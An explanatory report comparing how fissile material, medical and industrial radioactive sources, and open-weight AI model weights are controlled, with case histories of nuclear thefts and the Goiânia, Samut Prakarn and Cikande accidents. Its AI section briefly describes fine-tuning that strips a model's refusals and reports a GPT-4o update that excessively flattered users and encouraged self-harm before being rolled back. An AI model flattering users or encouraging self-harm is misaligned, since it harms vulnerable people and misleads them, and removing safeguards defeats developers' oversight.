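# Securing Widely Distributed Dangerous Capabilities: Radioactive Sources, Fissile Material and Open-Weight AI Models

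## What changes when a dangerous thing is held in many places instead of a few?

Fissile material is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon, and most of it is kept at a fairly small number of guarded sites. Radioactive sources are capsules or devices containing radioactive material, which hospitals, factories and laboratories routinely use in almost every country. The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that make the model work. A company can keep them on its own servers or publish them, and once they are published, anyone can hold a copy. All three have peaceful uses and can do harm, but they differ enormously in how many people hold them and who those people are.

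A government with a dozen plutonium stores can guard each one, measure its contents and vet everyone who has a key. It cannot do this for every hospital and road-building firm that has a radioactive source, so it depends on the holders to lock the source away, keep records and hand it back at the end of its life. Even a small failure rate then leads to many losses. In the United States, about 150,000 licensees had some two million devices containing sources and reported an average of 375 lost or stolen each year, according to *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear technology. That is only about 0.02% of the total, and most of the missing items were very weak. But at the same rate, a store of a thousand items would lose one roughly every five years, while the United States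 was losing about one a day.

Most of these holders also have a good reason to have the material or model, so restricting it burdens people who have done nothing wrong. This is much less of a concern when it is kept only in a few state stores.

### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion depends on a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and one or more new neutrons that can split further nuclei (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009, updated 2024). If every split causes two more, eighty rounds of doubling reach about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of plutonium.

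The two materials that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. Both materials are hard to get. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves nearly the same chemically and physically, so separating the two, known as enrichment, is difficult and expensive. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons-grade material typically contains 90% or more. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors. The chemistry for separating it from used fuel is well established, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

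The Union of Concerned Scientists regards the scarcity of weapon-usable material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Even so, the world held about 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 metric tons of separated plutonium in 2024, and not all of this has a military purpose. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, uranium and plutonium can also fuel power reactors or help produce medical isotopes.

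### Radioactive sources

A radioactive source contains unstable atoms that give off radiation as they break down. Its capsule holds the material in but lets the radiation out. Most sources measure between a few millimetres and several centimetres, and the IAEA's *What are Radioactive Sources?* warns that a source can look like a small, harmless piece of metal.

Radioactive sources have ordinary uses. In cancer therapy, a machine directs a beam from a cobalt-60 source at a tumour, because radiation kills fast-growing cells more quickly than healthy ones. Around 2010 there were more than 2,400 such machines worldwide, according to the IAEA's *The Use and Management of Sealed Radioactive Sources*. Sterilisation plants expose surgical gloves and sutures to racks of cobalt-60 inside a thick-walled room. Weld inspectors use a shielded iridium-192 source to take pictures through the metal of a pipeline,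 which is useful where there is no power supply for an X-ray machine. Several hundred thousand gauges also contain radioactive sources. A gauge holds a source and a detector in a fixed position, and the radiation that reaches the detector shows how thick a sheet of paper is or how full a tank is. Moisture gauges use neutrons, which the hydrogen in water slows down.

People who work with radioactive sources describe the amount of material by its activity rather than its weight, as the American training centre ORISE explains in *Guidance for Radiation Accident Management*. Activity is the number of atoms that break down, or decay, each second, and one becquerel (Bq) is one decay per second. Older documents use the curie, which equals 37 billion becquerels according to *Becquerel (Bq)*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A source for calibrating instruments may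 have tens of thousands of becquerels, and one for cancer therapy hundreds of trillions (a trillion becquerels is a terabecquerel, TBq).

A radioactive source loses half its activity in each half-life, so a source that starts at activity A₀ has A₀ × ½^(t/T) left after time t, where T is the half-life. Iridium-192 has a half-life of 74 days, so a weld inspector's source loses about 99.9% of its activity in two years. The half-life of cobalt-60 is 5.27 years, so a strong therapy source of 370 TBq would still have about 27 TBq after two decades, when the clinic may already have replaced the machine. That is nearly 900 times the activity at which the IAEA's category system begins to count cobalt-60 as dangerous.

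However many sources someone collects, they will not make a nuclear explosion, because this kind of decay does not multiply. A cobalt-60 atom breaks down in its own time, emits gamma rays and leaves behind ordinary nickel, and nothing it emits makes the next cobalt atom break down sooner. A thousand sources give a thousand times the radiation and no chain reaction. (A few sources do contain plutonium-239, in amounts well short of what a bomb needs.)

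Strong radiation from a radioactive source damages living tissue. Someone who handles a source in the most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories for more than a few minutes would probably be permanently injured. Staying close to the unshielded material for between a few minutes and an hour would probably be fatal, according to the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*.

A source can also contaminate a district if the capsule breaks or somebody opens it. How far the material spreads depends on its form. Cobalt-60 is a solid metal, but the caesium-137 in blood irradiators is a compressed powder that dissolves in water and disperses fairly easily, according to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021). A "dirty bomb" uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material deliberately. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* says the explosive would usually hurt more people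 than the radiation would, and the contamination would reach a few blocks or miles. Nobody had set one off when the National Academies reported, but its committee thought cleanup and the lost use of buildings could cost billions of dollars.

A disused radioactive source is one that its holder no longer uses, and does not intend to use, for its licensed purpose. An orphan source is under no regulatory control, because someone abandoned, lost, misplaced or stole it, passed it on without permission, or never registered it. Both definitions come from the IAEA's code of conduct for radioactive sources, which the agency put to its board in *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003).

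### Model weights, hosted models and fine-tuning

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, turns an input such as a question into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text or images and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The resulting weights are stored as files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

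Users reach a hosted model through its provider's servers, using an app or their own software, while the provider keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training process. Downloading the weights doesn't guarantee being able to use them, because the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, although users can rent the hardware.

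Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Suppose a small company that sells software to rural clinics wants a model that turns a doctor's dictation into a tidy medical note. It can't train its own model from scratch, so it downloads an open-weight model, collects two thousand dictations with the notes doctors wrote from them, and trains the model on these for a few hours on rented machines. The training changes the weights slightly, and the company now has a second set of files, containing a model that writes notes in the style its customers want. It can run this model on a computer inside the clinic, so patient records never leave the building.

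The original developer does not know that any of this has happened. It also would not know if someone else downloaded the same model and trained it on examples of answering requests that the original refuses. Even the clinic company may have unintentionally weakened the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this.

Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning as a service. The company would then upload its two thousand examples, and the provider would train the model and keep the resulting weights. The provider could look at the examples before training and turn the customer away.

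The provider of a hosted model can also filter inputs and outputs, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes. It can decide who gets access and reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

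*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises these differences as five properties of downloadable models. More people can access the models, users can customise them further and run them locally, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The clinic company benefits from the first three properties, but the same download also brings the last two, which worry people who study misuse.

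### Eight points of comparison

The table puts the three side by side. It covers open-weight models only, since a hosted model's weights stay with one holder.

| | Fissile material | Radioactive sources | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | A short list of states, plus some reactors and fuel plants | About 150,000 licensees in the United States alone in the early 2000s | Unknown; one model had over 3 million downloads a month |
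| Usefulness to ordinary holders | Low outside reactors and isotope production | High for hospitals, factories and builders | High for companies, researchers and speakers of neglected languages |
| Worst single harm | A nuclear explosion in a city | Deaths among those exposed, or a contaminated district | Depends on what the model can do, and experts disagree |
| Cost of making one | An enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant | A reactor or accelerator to make the material, then a capsule | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
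| Ease of detecting one | Harder for uranium than for plutonium | Easy with an instrument close by, unless there is shielding | A file emits nothing, and private use is out of the developer's sight |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, exactly and almost for free |
| Does it lose potency? | Hardly at all in a human lifetime | Yes, over months or over centuries | The file does not, though newer models may overtake it |
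| Can anyone take it back? | Yes, if the holder agrees or a state compels it | Yes, if somebody knows where it is | No, once other people have copies |

Some rows of the table, including detection, cover a good deal of variation. Radiation makes most sources detectable, and many emergency crews already carry equipment that picks it up. Highly enriched uranium, the most dangerous item in the table, can be among the harder ones to find because it emits much less radiation than its reputation suggests. National Academies figures put the gamma dose from weapons-grade plutonium at roughly 600 times that from weapons-grade uranium.

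The difficulty of production also limits access differently in each case. The need for an enrichment plant is an obstacle for any would-be bomb-maker who cannot steal or buy the material. Making cobalt-60 requires a reactor, and the National Academies counted only 21 that produced it, in five countries, but a hospital can order the finished source. The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it once, and later users pay for the download and hardware, plus any fine-tuning they want.

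Recovering an item may require finding it first, and nearly always requires paying someone to collect and store it. The work is slow, but between 2007 and 2009 the IAEA helped to recover 5,082 disused radioactive sources and put them into national stores. An operator can also dilute highly enriched uranium with natural uranium until it is fit only for reactor fuel.

The National Academies committee listed eight characteristics that affect how risky a radioactive source is, including its activity, its half-life, how easily the material disperses, how common such sources are and how easily someone can carry one off. The list does not include ease of copying because radioactive material cannot be copied.

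Guards and locked stores suit dangerous things with few holders, but moisture gauges and laptops are too numerous to guard individually. Regulators of radioactive sources have spent decades trying other controls, including licences, registers, inspections, return schemes, detectors at scrapyards, and replacement machines that need no radioactive source. Only some of these depend on the holder being careful. Which controls still work when there are many ordinary holders who are sometimes careless?

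## How is fissile material kept secure?

Governments control fissile material mainly by controlling the few plants that can make it. They guard and count what these plants produce, and let international inspectors check the count for some of it. Several countries have also shipped surplus material abroad or diluted it.

Fissile material has to be protected from governments as well as thieves, because a state with civilian plutonium could secretly move some into a weapons programme. IAEA inspectors check for such transfers, and the agency calls this work safeguards. The agency has no formal authority to protect a plant against criminals or dishonest employees, as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). National regulators, police and guards are responsible for that protection.

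### Controlling production

Weapon-usable material comes from enrichment plants and from reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. To control who can build such plants, exporting countries have kept a "trigger list" of equipment made specially for them since the 1970s. They export these items to countries without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Separate guidelines cover ordinary industrial equipment that would also help a bomb programme.

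A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. The full inspection procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so they do not apply to ore in a mine.

The operator of a new plant must also give the IAEA the plant's design. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has hundreds of tanks, and the IAEA decided that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards. Its inspectors checked the operator's calibration of these tanks, traced the critical pipes, and laser-scanned the layout so they could spot later changes. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), this work was slow and expensive, partly because the agency settled its requirements late.

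None of this helps with a plant that inspectors don't know about. After inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries, the IAEA in 1997 adopted a model for stronger agreements, under which states report more and inspectors can visit more places. Even so, Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded the agency could not be sure of finding every hidden site.

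### How much there is, and who has it

In its latest estimates, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts stocks at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 metric tons of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tons of the uranium is in weapons or available for them. Only about 8 tons, less than 1% of the total, is under international safeguards.

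Inspectors see more of the plutonium. About 430 of the 570 tons is not available for weapons, including large civilian stocks in Britain, France, Japan and Russia. Some form of international safeguards or monitoring covers 165 tons. Russia and the United States have about 90% of the plutonium that is in weapons or available for them.

The number of countries with weapon-usable material has fallen by more than half since the early 1990s. Former US senator Sam Nunn, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*, put the number at 52 in 1992 and 35 at the start of 2010. The security index page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn helped to found, now lists 22 countries with at least a kilogram. The earlier counts may not have used the same threshold, but the number has clearly fallen.

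### Counting the stock

The IAEA measures possible losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure may be too high. The Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014) estimates that a country like Japan could in theory make 2,600 weapons from eight metric tons of plutonium, or one for about every 3 kg.

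Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, or within three months if the material is still inside used fuel. These deadlines roughly follow the time it would take to turn the material into bomb parts, which the IAEA estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and one to three months for used fuel. A bomb-maker with metal or oxide could therefore finish the parts before the one-month deadline.

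To find out whether anything is missing, the operator takes stock at intervals and works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, sends out 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for. That doesn't mean anyone has stolen plutonium, because the gap is well within normal measurement error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a reprocessing plant, and 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

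A real loss would have to be much larger to be detected reliably. Suppose the inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the 80 kg is one standard deviation, they must set the alarm at 1.645 × 80 kg, and the loss must be twice that, or about 263 kg. This is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg.

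More frequent stocktaking makes smaller losses detectable. If the plant took stock every month with the same 1% error, each calculation would cover about 667 kg and the smallest detectable loss would drop to 22 kg. But that is still nearly three significant quantities, and an employee who removed 700 g a month would have more than 8 kg within a year.

According to Ehinger and Johnson, Rokkasho's planners always knew that measurement alone would not be enough. The plant therefore has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and an on-site laboratory where inspectors can analyse samples. Anyone diverting plutonium would have to avoid detection by these as well as in the accounts. Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained inspectors the most valuable resource.

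Counting is far more reliable when the material stays in sealed, numbered items. A store with 400 sealed cans should have 400 at the next inspection, and any difference means somebody has made a mistake or a can is missing. Inspectors also need to check the seals and measure some of the contents, in case someone has swapped a can for a dummy. Powders and liquids are much harder to account for because they stick to equipment and end up in scrap and waste. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% for stored waste.

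At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the 17 glove boxes where workers handled it. Glove boxes are sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported in May 1994 that the designers had expected about 1.5 kg to stick inside each box, or some 25 kg in all. By then about 69 kg had accumulated, and three of the boxes contained more than half of it.

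Engineers had built an instrument to measure the plutonium without opening the boxes, but Lyman gives its uncertainty as about 15%, or more than 10 kg out of 69 kg. The IAEA therefore could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a Washington campaign group made the dispute public. Japanese officials insisted that the plutonium was not missing, and even a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power doubted that it had left the plant. They were probably right, but proving it took more than two years and cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

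An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England showed that nuclear material accounting can take months to reveal a large loss. In 2004 a pipe inside the plant began leaking dissolved fuel, and nobody noticed for eight months. The leaked liquid eventually contained about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The accounting staff noticed the discrepancy before the safety staff noticed the leak, but a thief would have had plenty of time to get away.

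### Guarding it, and what the law requires

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its 2005 Amendment are the only legally binding international agreements on protecting civilian nuclear material and facilities, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025). The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026) states that the original convention opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. Its protection rules dealt mainly with international transport. NTI explains that governments insisted during the negotiations that domestic security was their own responsibility, and changed their minds only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

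The Amendment, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), took effect in May 2016. It extends the duties to nuclear facilities and to material in use and storage inside a country. Each member state must protect material against theft, respond quickly if any goes missing, protect facilities against sabotage, pass the necessary laws and appoint a regulator. It must also apply twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One calls for stricter protection where theft would be more dangerous, and another calls for successive layers of defence.

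The treaty does not specify how many guards a site needs or how fast they must arrive. INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, a set of IAEA recommendations, gives more detailed advice on such matters. The Amendment's preamble says that recommendations of this sort "can provide guidance", but the treaty does not oblige states to follow them.

By 2025 the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material had 165 parties, and 138 of them had also joined its Amendment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists every nuclear-armed state except North Korea among the 138. However, the treaty excludes military material, which made up 83% of world stocks according to an NTI report covered by Exchange Monitor. Outsiders therefore have to trust the states that own this material to keep it secure.

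### When protection failed

Russia suffered several thefts of fissile material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Over several months in 1992, an employee of the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary processing losses. The police caught him by chance. The next year a thief entered a naval fuel store in Murmansk through a hole in the fence, broke a padlock and left with more than 4 kg of enriched uranium. The authorities recovered the material in both cases. Better measurement might have exposed the first theft sooner, while a decent fence and a guard would have been enough to prevent the second.

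Security has failed in wealthy countries too. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace protesters broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that houses most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They sang and chanted outside it until a single guard came to look 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

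The alarms at Y-12 went off, but false alarms were routine and the guards had become used to ignoring them. The cameras that could have shown them what was happening were broken. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to the alarms, and a failure to maintain critical equipment. Y-12 had several layers of defence, as the convention's principles recommend, but they depended on one another. Without working cameras, the guards had no quick way to tell a real alarm from a false one.

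### Removing and diluting it

A country that gives up its fissile material no longer has to guard it. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam removed all or most of their stocks in the years around the nuclear security summits that began in 2010, according to NTI's *For Professors*, a page of teaching materials. Japan also agreed to send 331 kg of plutonium to the United States, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

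The dilution of highly enriched uranium is known as down-blending. Diluting 1 kg from 90% to 4%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, takes about 26 kg of natural uranium:

(90 − 4) ÷ (4 − 0.7) ≈ 26

Diluting one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium, about 28 kg, would produce roughly 750 kg of reactor fuel. Nobody could make a bomb from this fuel without an enrichment plant, and the IAEA estimates that conversion to weapons use would take three to twelve months, compared with seven to ten days for the original uranium. The operator can also sell the fuel to help pay for the dilution.

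Plutonium is harder to get rid of. Operators can mix it with uranium to make reactor fuel, but the two are different elements, so a chemist can separate them. The IAEA estimates that turning fresh mixed fuel into plutonium bomb parts would take one to three weeks, about as long as starting from plutonium oxide. Burning the fuel in a reactor provides more protection because it leaves the remaining plutonium inside highly radioactive waste.

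In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised not to use some of their surplus fissile material for weapons and eliminated part of it. IPFM says this effort has stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and it has offered the material to industry instead. In October 2025 Russia formally left the joint agreement on disposing of plutonium. The United States still down-blends some highly enriched uranium.

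France, meanwhile, has said it will use plutonium and uranium from its dismantled weapons to build new ones if necessary. Fewer countries have weapon-usable material than in 1992, but even before these decisions, NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security* reported that eight countries had increased their stocks over three years, and that the median security score of countries with such material had fallen for the first time.

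### What this model depends on

Guarding existing stocks is worthwhile only while new material is hard to make. Enrichment is the weaker point. Lyman worries that the operator of a legal plant could reconfigure it to produce highly enriched uranium, or that a country could feed uranium into a hidden plant. If a small workshop could produce highly enriched uranium, guarding the known sites would provide little security.

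The number of sites also has to be small enough for governments to spend heavily on each one. The cleanup at Tokai cost about $6 million per glove box, and Rokkasho has inspection equipment that no regulator could afford to put in every hospital. Even Y-12, with its own guard force and an overriding reason to be careful, failed to keep its cameras working.

Securing fissile material also requires the owner's cooperation. International inspectors can report a discrepancy, but at Tokai they could not make the operator open the boxes. They also have no access to most military stocks. The countries that gave up their uranium agreed to do so.

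Removal also works because nobody can copy the material, so a country that ships all its uranium abroad has none left for a thief to take.

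## How do medical and industrial sources escape control?

Radioactive sources often escape control through neglect. A hospital or factory stops using a machine that contains one and abandons it or passes it to somebody without a licence. People looking for scrap metal then take the machine apart without knowing what is inside. This happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 and near Bangkok in 2000, and seven people died in the two accidents. In 2025 an Indonesian steel plant melted scrap containing caesium-137, and investigators struggled to work out where the metal had come from.

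### Goiânia, 1987

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private cancer clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people. In 1971 Brazil's nuclear regulator, CNEN, let it import a caesium-137 source for a therapy machine. The licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for the source and required them to report any significant change to CNEN, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988).

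Around the end of 1985 the clinic moved to a new building, taking a cobalt-60 machine but leaving the caesium machine behind amid a dispute over who owned the old building's contents. CNEN did not receive the notice that the licence required. Most of the old building was then torn down, but the treatment rooms were left standing and vagrants apparently used them. State health authorities were responsible for inspecting medical sites, and some were more thorough than others.

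The machine stood there for about 21 months. In September 1987 two men heard there was valuable equipment on the site. They removed the part that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. By 13 September both were vomiting. They blamed something they had eaten, and a doctor who saw one of them two days later agreed. The other man kept working on the metal in his garden and pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. He thought the material inside might be gunpowder and tried to light it.

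On 18 September he sold the pieces to a junkyard. That night the junkyard's owner noticed a blue glow from the capsule. He thought the powder inside might be valuable, or even supernatural, so he took the capsule into his house and invited neighbours and relatives to look at it. Some of them went home with fragments the size of rice grains, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The owner's brother put some on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled it while she ate.

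Ten days after the sale, the owner's wife was convinced that the powder was making people ill. She and an employee put the remains of the source in a bag and took the bag by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor it was "killing her family". He left the bag on his desk for a while, then moved it to a chair in the courtyard. Doctors at the local hospital for tropical diseases had been treating other victims for the wrong illness, but one doctor had begun to suspect radiation.

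The next morning a medical physicist visiting Goiânia borrowed a detector from an office that prospected for uranium. The needle hit the top of the scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed the detector was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

The four people who died were the junkyard owner's wife, her niece and two employees who had worked on the metal. Their estimated doses ranged from 4.5 to just over 6 grays (Gy), a unit of absorbed radiation. The owner survived an estimated 7 Gy, possibly because he spent more time out of the house and received the dose in stages. The IAEA counted 28 people with radiation burns. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with contamination on or inside their bodies.

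All this came from 93 grams of material with an activity of 50.9 TBq. The caesium was a salt that dissolves and spreads easily, and workers had to demolish seven houses and fill 275 lorries with waste. The IAEA blames the large volume of waste on very strict cleanup limits, which officials had set under political pressure.

The IAEA considered Brazil's regulations appropriate, but CNEN relied on the clinic to report changes, and without a report its records would not show that the clinic was empty. The IAEA suggested that anyone responsible for a strong source could send the regulator a postcard each time they checked it, so that a missing card would prompt an investigation. If cards had been due every six months, a missing one could have alerted CNEN to the problem more than a year before the two men arrived.

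### Samut Prakarn, 2000

In 1981, a Bangkok hospital installed a new 196 TBq source in its Siemens cobalt-60 therapy machine. By 1994 the source had apparently become too weak for practical use, and the hospital retired the machine. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002) explains why the machine was then so hard to dispose of.

Siemens no longer made this kind of machine and was reportedly unwilling to take the source back. Its local agent had gone bankrupt. The hospital was buying a replacement from Nordion, a Canadian manufacturer, but Nordion could not accept a source it had not made. The hospital had no room to store the old machine, so it sold the machine to Nordion's Thai agent, KSE. The hospital reportedly did not tell the regulator, the Office of Atomic Energy for Peace, and KSE had no licence for the source.

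In 1993 KSE proposed storing disused sources on a site 400 km north of Bangkok. The regulator thought the site was not secure enough and advised the company to obtain a licence or hand the sources over, but private companies had to pay for the regulator to collect and store their sources. In 1996 inspectors checking a shipment to Canada apparently discovered that KSE had three unlicensed sources, and the company still had them in 1999. The regulator had only eight inspectors for about 650 licences and could not carry out its annual inspections properly.

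That year KSE lost the lease on its warehouse. It moved the three machines to a car park belonging to its parent company, reportedly without telling the regulator. The fence had gaps, and people from the apartments across the street played football near the machines.

In late January 2000, a group of scrap collectors obtained part of one machine. They said they had bought it, although the IAEA reports that someone had apparently stolen it from the car park. The machine carried the trefoil, the three-bladed radiation warning symbol, but the collectors did not know what it meant and could not read the language of the written warning. On 1 February they took the metal to a junkyard in Samut Prakarn, near Bangkok, where an employee cut it open with a torch and the source fell out unnoticed.

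Several of the men had headaches and nausea the same day. The junkyard's owner eventually suspected the metal and had someone throw away two small pieces of it, but these were not radioactive. The source was still in the scrap pile on 18 February, when doctors at a local hospital compared three patients with similar symptoms, suspected radiation and called the regulator.

Two officers reached the hospital within an hour and a half. As they drove towards the junkyard that evening, their detector readings climbed to about 20 times the normal level. Near the scrap pile the dose rate reached 10 sieverts an hour. For gamma rays a sievert is equivalent to a gray, so half an hour there would have given someone roughly the dose that killed people in Goiânia. An emergency team waited for the moonlight to fade, located the source with a fluorescent screen, and recovered it shortly after midnight on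 20 February using an electromagnet on a bamboo pole.

Ten people received high doses, and three of them, two junkyard employees and the owner's husband, died within two months. Another 1,872 people lived within 100 metres of the junkyard, and health workers examined nearly half of them.

The emergency team estimated the activity of the source at 15.7 TBq. This is about what radioactive decay would leave after 19 years:

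196 × ½^(19 ÷ 5.27) ≈ 16 TBq

A source too weak to treat patients efficiently could therefore still kill. This one had less than a third of the activity of the Goiânia source and caused nearly as many deaths. But the cobalt was solid metal and its capsule stayed intact, so there was no contamination to clean up.

The IAEA concluded that Thailand could have prevented the accident by applying the lessons of a very similar one in Istanbul about a year earlier. According to the IAEA's report on the Istanbul accident, eighteen people, including seven children, went to hospital, and ten adults showed symptoms of acute radiation exposure.

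### Cikande, 2025

PT Peter Metal Technology, a company in Indonesia's Modern Cikande Industrial Estate, melted scrap to make steel, and some of the scrap contained caesium-137. The estate is 68 km from Jakarta and houses more than 270 companies, according to Indonesia Business Post's *Indonesia finds Caesium-137 contamination in 22 factories after US shrimp alert*.

Caesium separates from steel at furnace temperature. According to the Canadian news site Castanet, Thailand's nuclear agency explained this after a caesium gauge disappeared from a Thai power plant, in what police suspected was another theft for scrap. At Cikande, fine particles apparently carried the caesium through the air to other factories.

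Radiation detectors at Dutch Customs raised the first alarm on 23 July 2025, when they flagged a container of Indonesian sneakers on its way to Switzerland. The shoes contained up to 1.3 becquerels of caesium-137 per gram, mostly in the soles, against a Dutch limit of 0.1, according to ANVS (2026), the Dutch nuclear regulator. The danger to anyone wearing them was very small. Keeping the shoes under a bed for two years would give someone about the same dose as one dental X-ray. ANVS reported the find to other countries and says this prompted Indonesia's regulator, BAPETEN, to start looking for the source.

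In August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found caesium-137 in frozen shrimp from the same estate. The Dutch had found the contamination first, though Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia Probes Possible Crime Behind Radioactive Contamination in Banten* credits the FDA with uncovering it. Indonesia suspended work at the shrimp plant on 22 August and set up a task force on 11 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Government confirms widespread radioactive contamination at Banten industrial hub* (2025).

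Inspectors found the raw shrimp safe but detected caesium in the shrimp plant's blower and ventilator. Tempo's *Did Indonesia's Shrimp Radioactive Contamination Come from a Neighboring Factory?* describes how they widened the search to two kilometres and found higher levels of radiation in a scrap pile outside the shrimp plant and at the steel plant. The steel plant had stopped operating by then.

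BAPETEN initially identified 22 contaminated factories and 13 other contaminated sites, such as scrapyards. The authorities arranged health checks for more than 1,500 nearby residents, and some workers lost their jobs, according to Mongabay's *Radioactive leak in Banten exposes workers to danger, reveals regulatory failures* (2025). The FDA began requiring outside certification of each shipment from Indonesian shrimp and spice companies with known contamination, according to Asia News Network's *Irradiated neighbourhood*. BAPETEN announced in April 2026 that the cleanup was complete, after workers had removed 1,136 tons of material.

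Officials at first thought the caesium had come from abroad. On 23 September 2025 the environment minister, Hanif Faisol Nurofiq, argued that this was likely, since Indonesia had no nuclear power plants, Indonesia Sentinel reported. The argument was weak, because factories in countries without nuclear power also buy gauges containing caesium-137. Indonesia had already prosecuted someone over caesium-137 found at a housing complex near Jakarta in 2020.

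Investigators considered both imported scrap and a leak from commercial use as possible sources. But the government acted on the import theory and stopped recommending permits to import scrap metal. In October the minister conceded that "our control may have been slightly overlooked" even when importers had all their permits, in remarks reproduced by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (APSN, 2025).

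The official account changed on 4 December, when the task force's spokesman, Bara Krishna Hasibuan, said that the steel plant had bought its contaminated scrap from domestic suppliers (Pratiwi 2025, *Tempo*). The plant had acquired 3,448.7 tons of raw material in all. The suppliers could have obtained some of this metal from abroad. But if the caesium came from a gauge that an Indonesian factory had thrown away, tighter import rules would not have stopped it.

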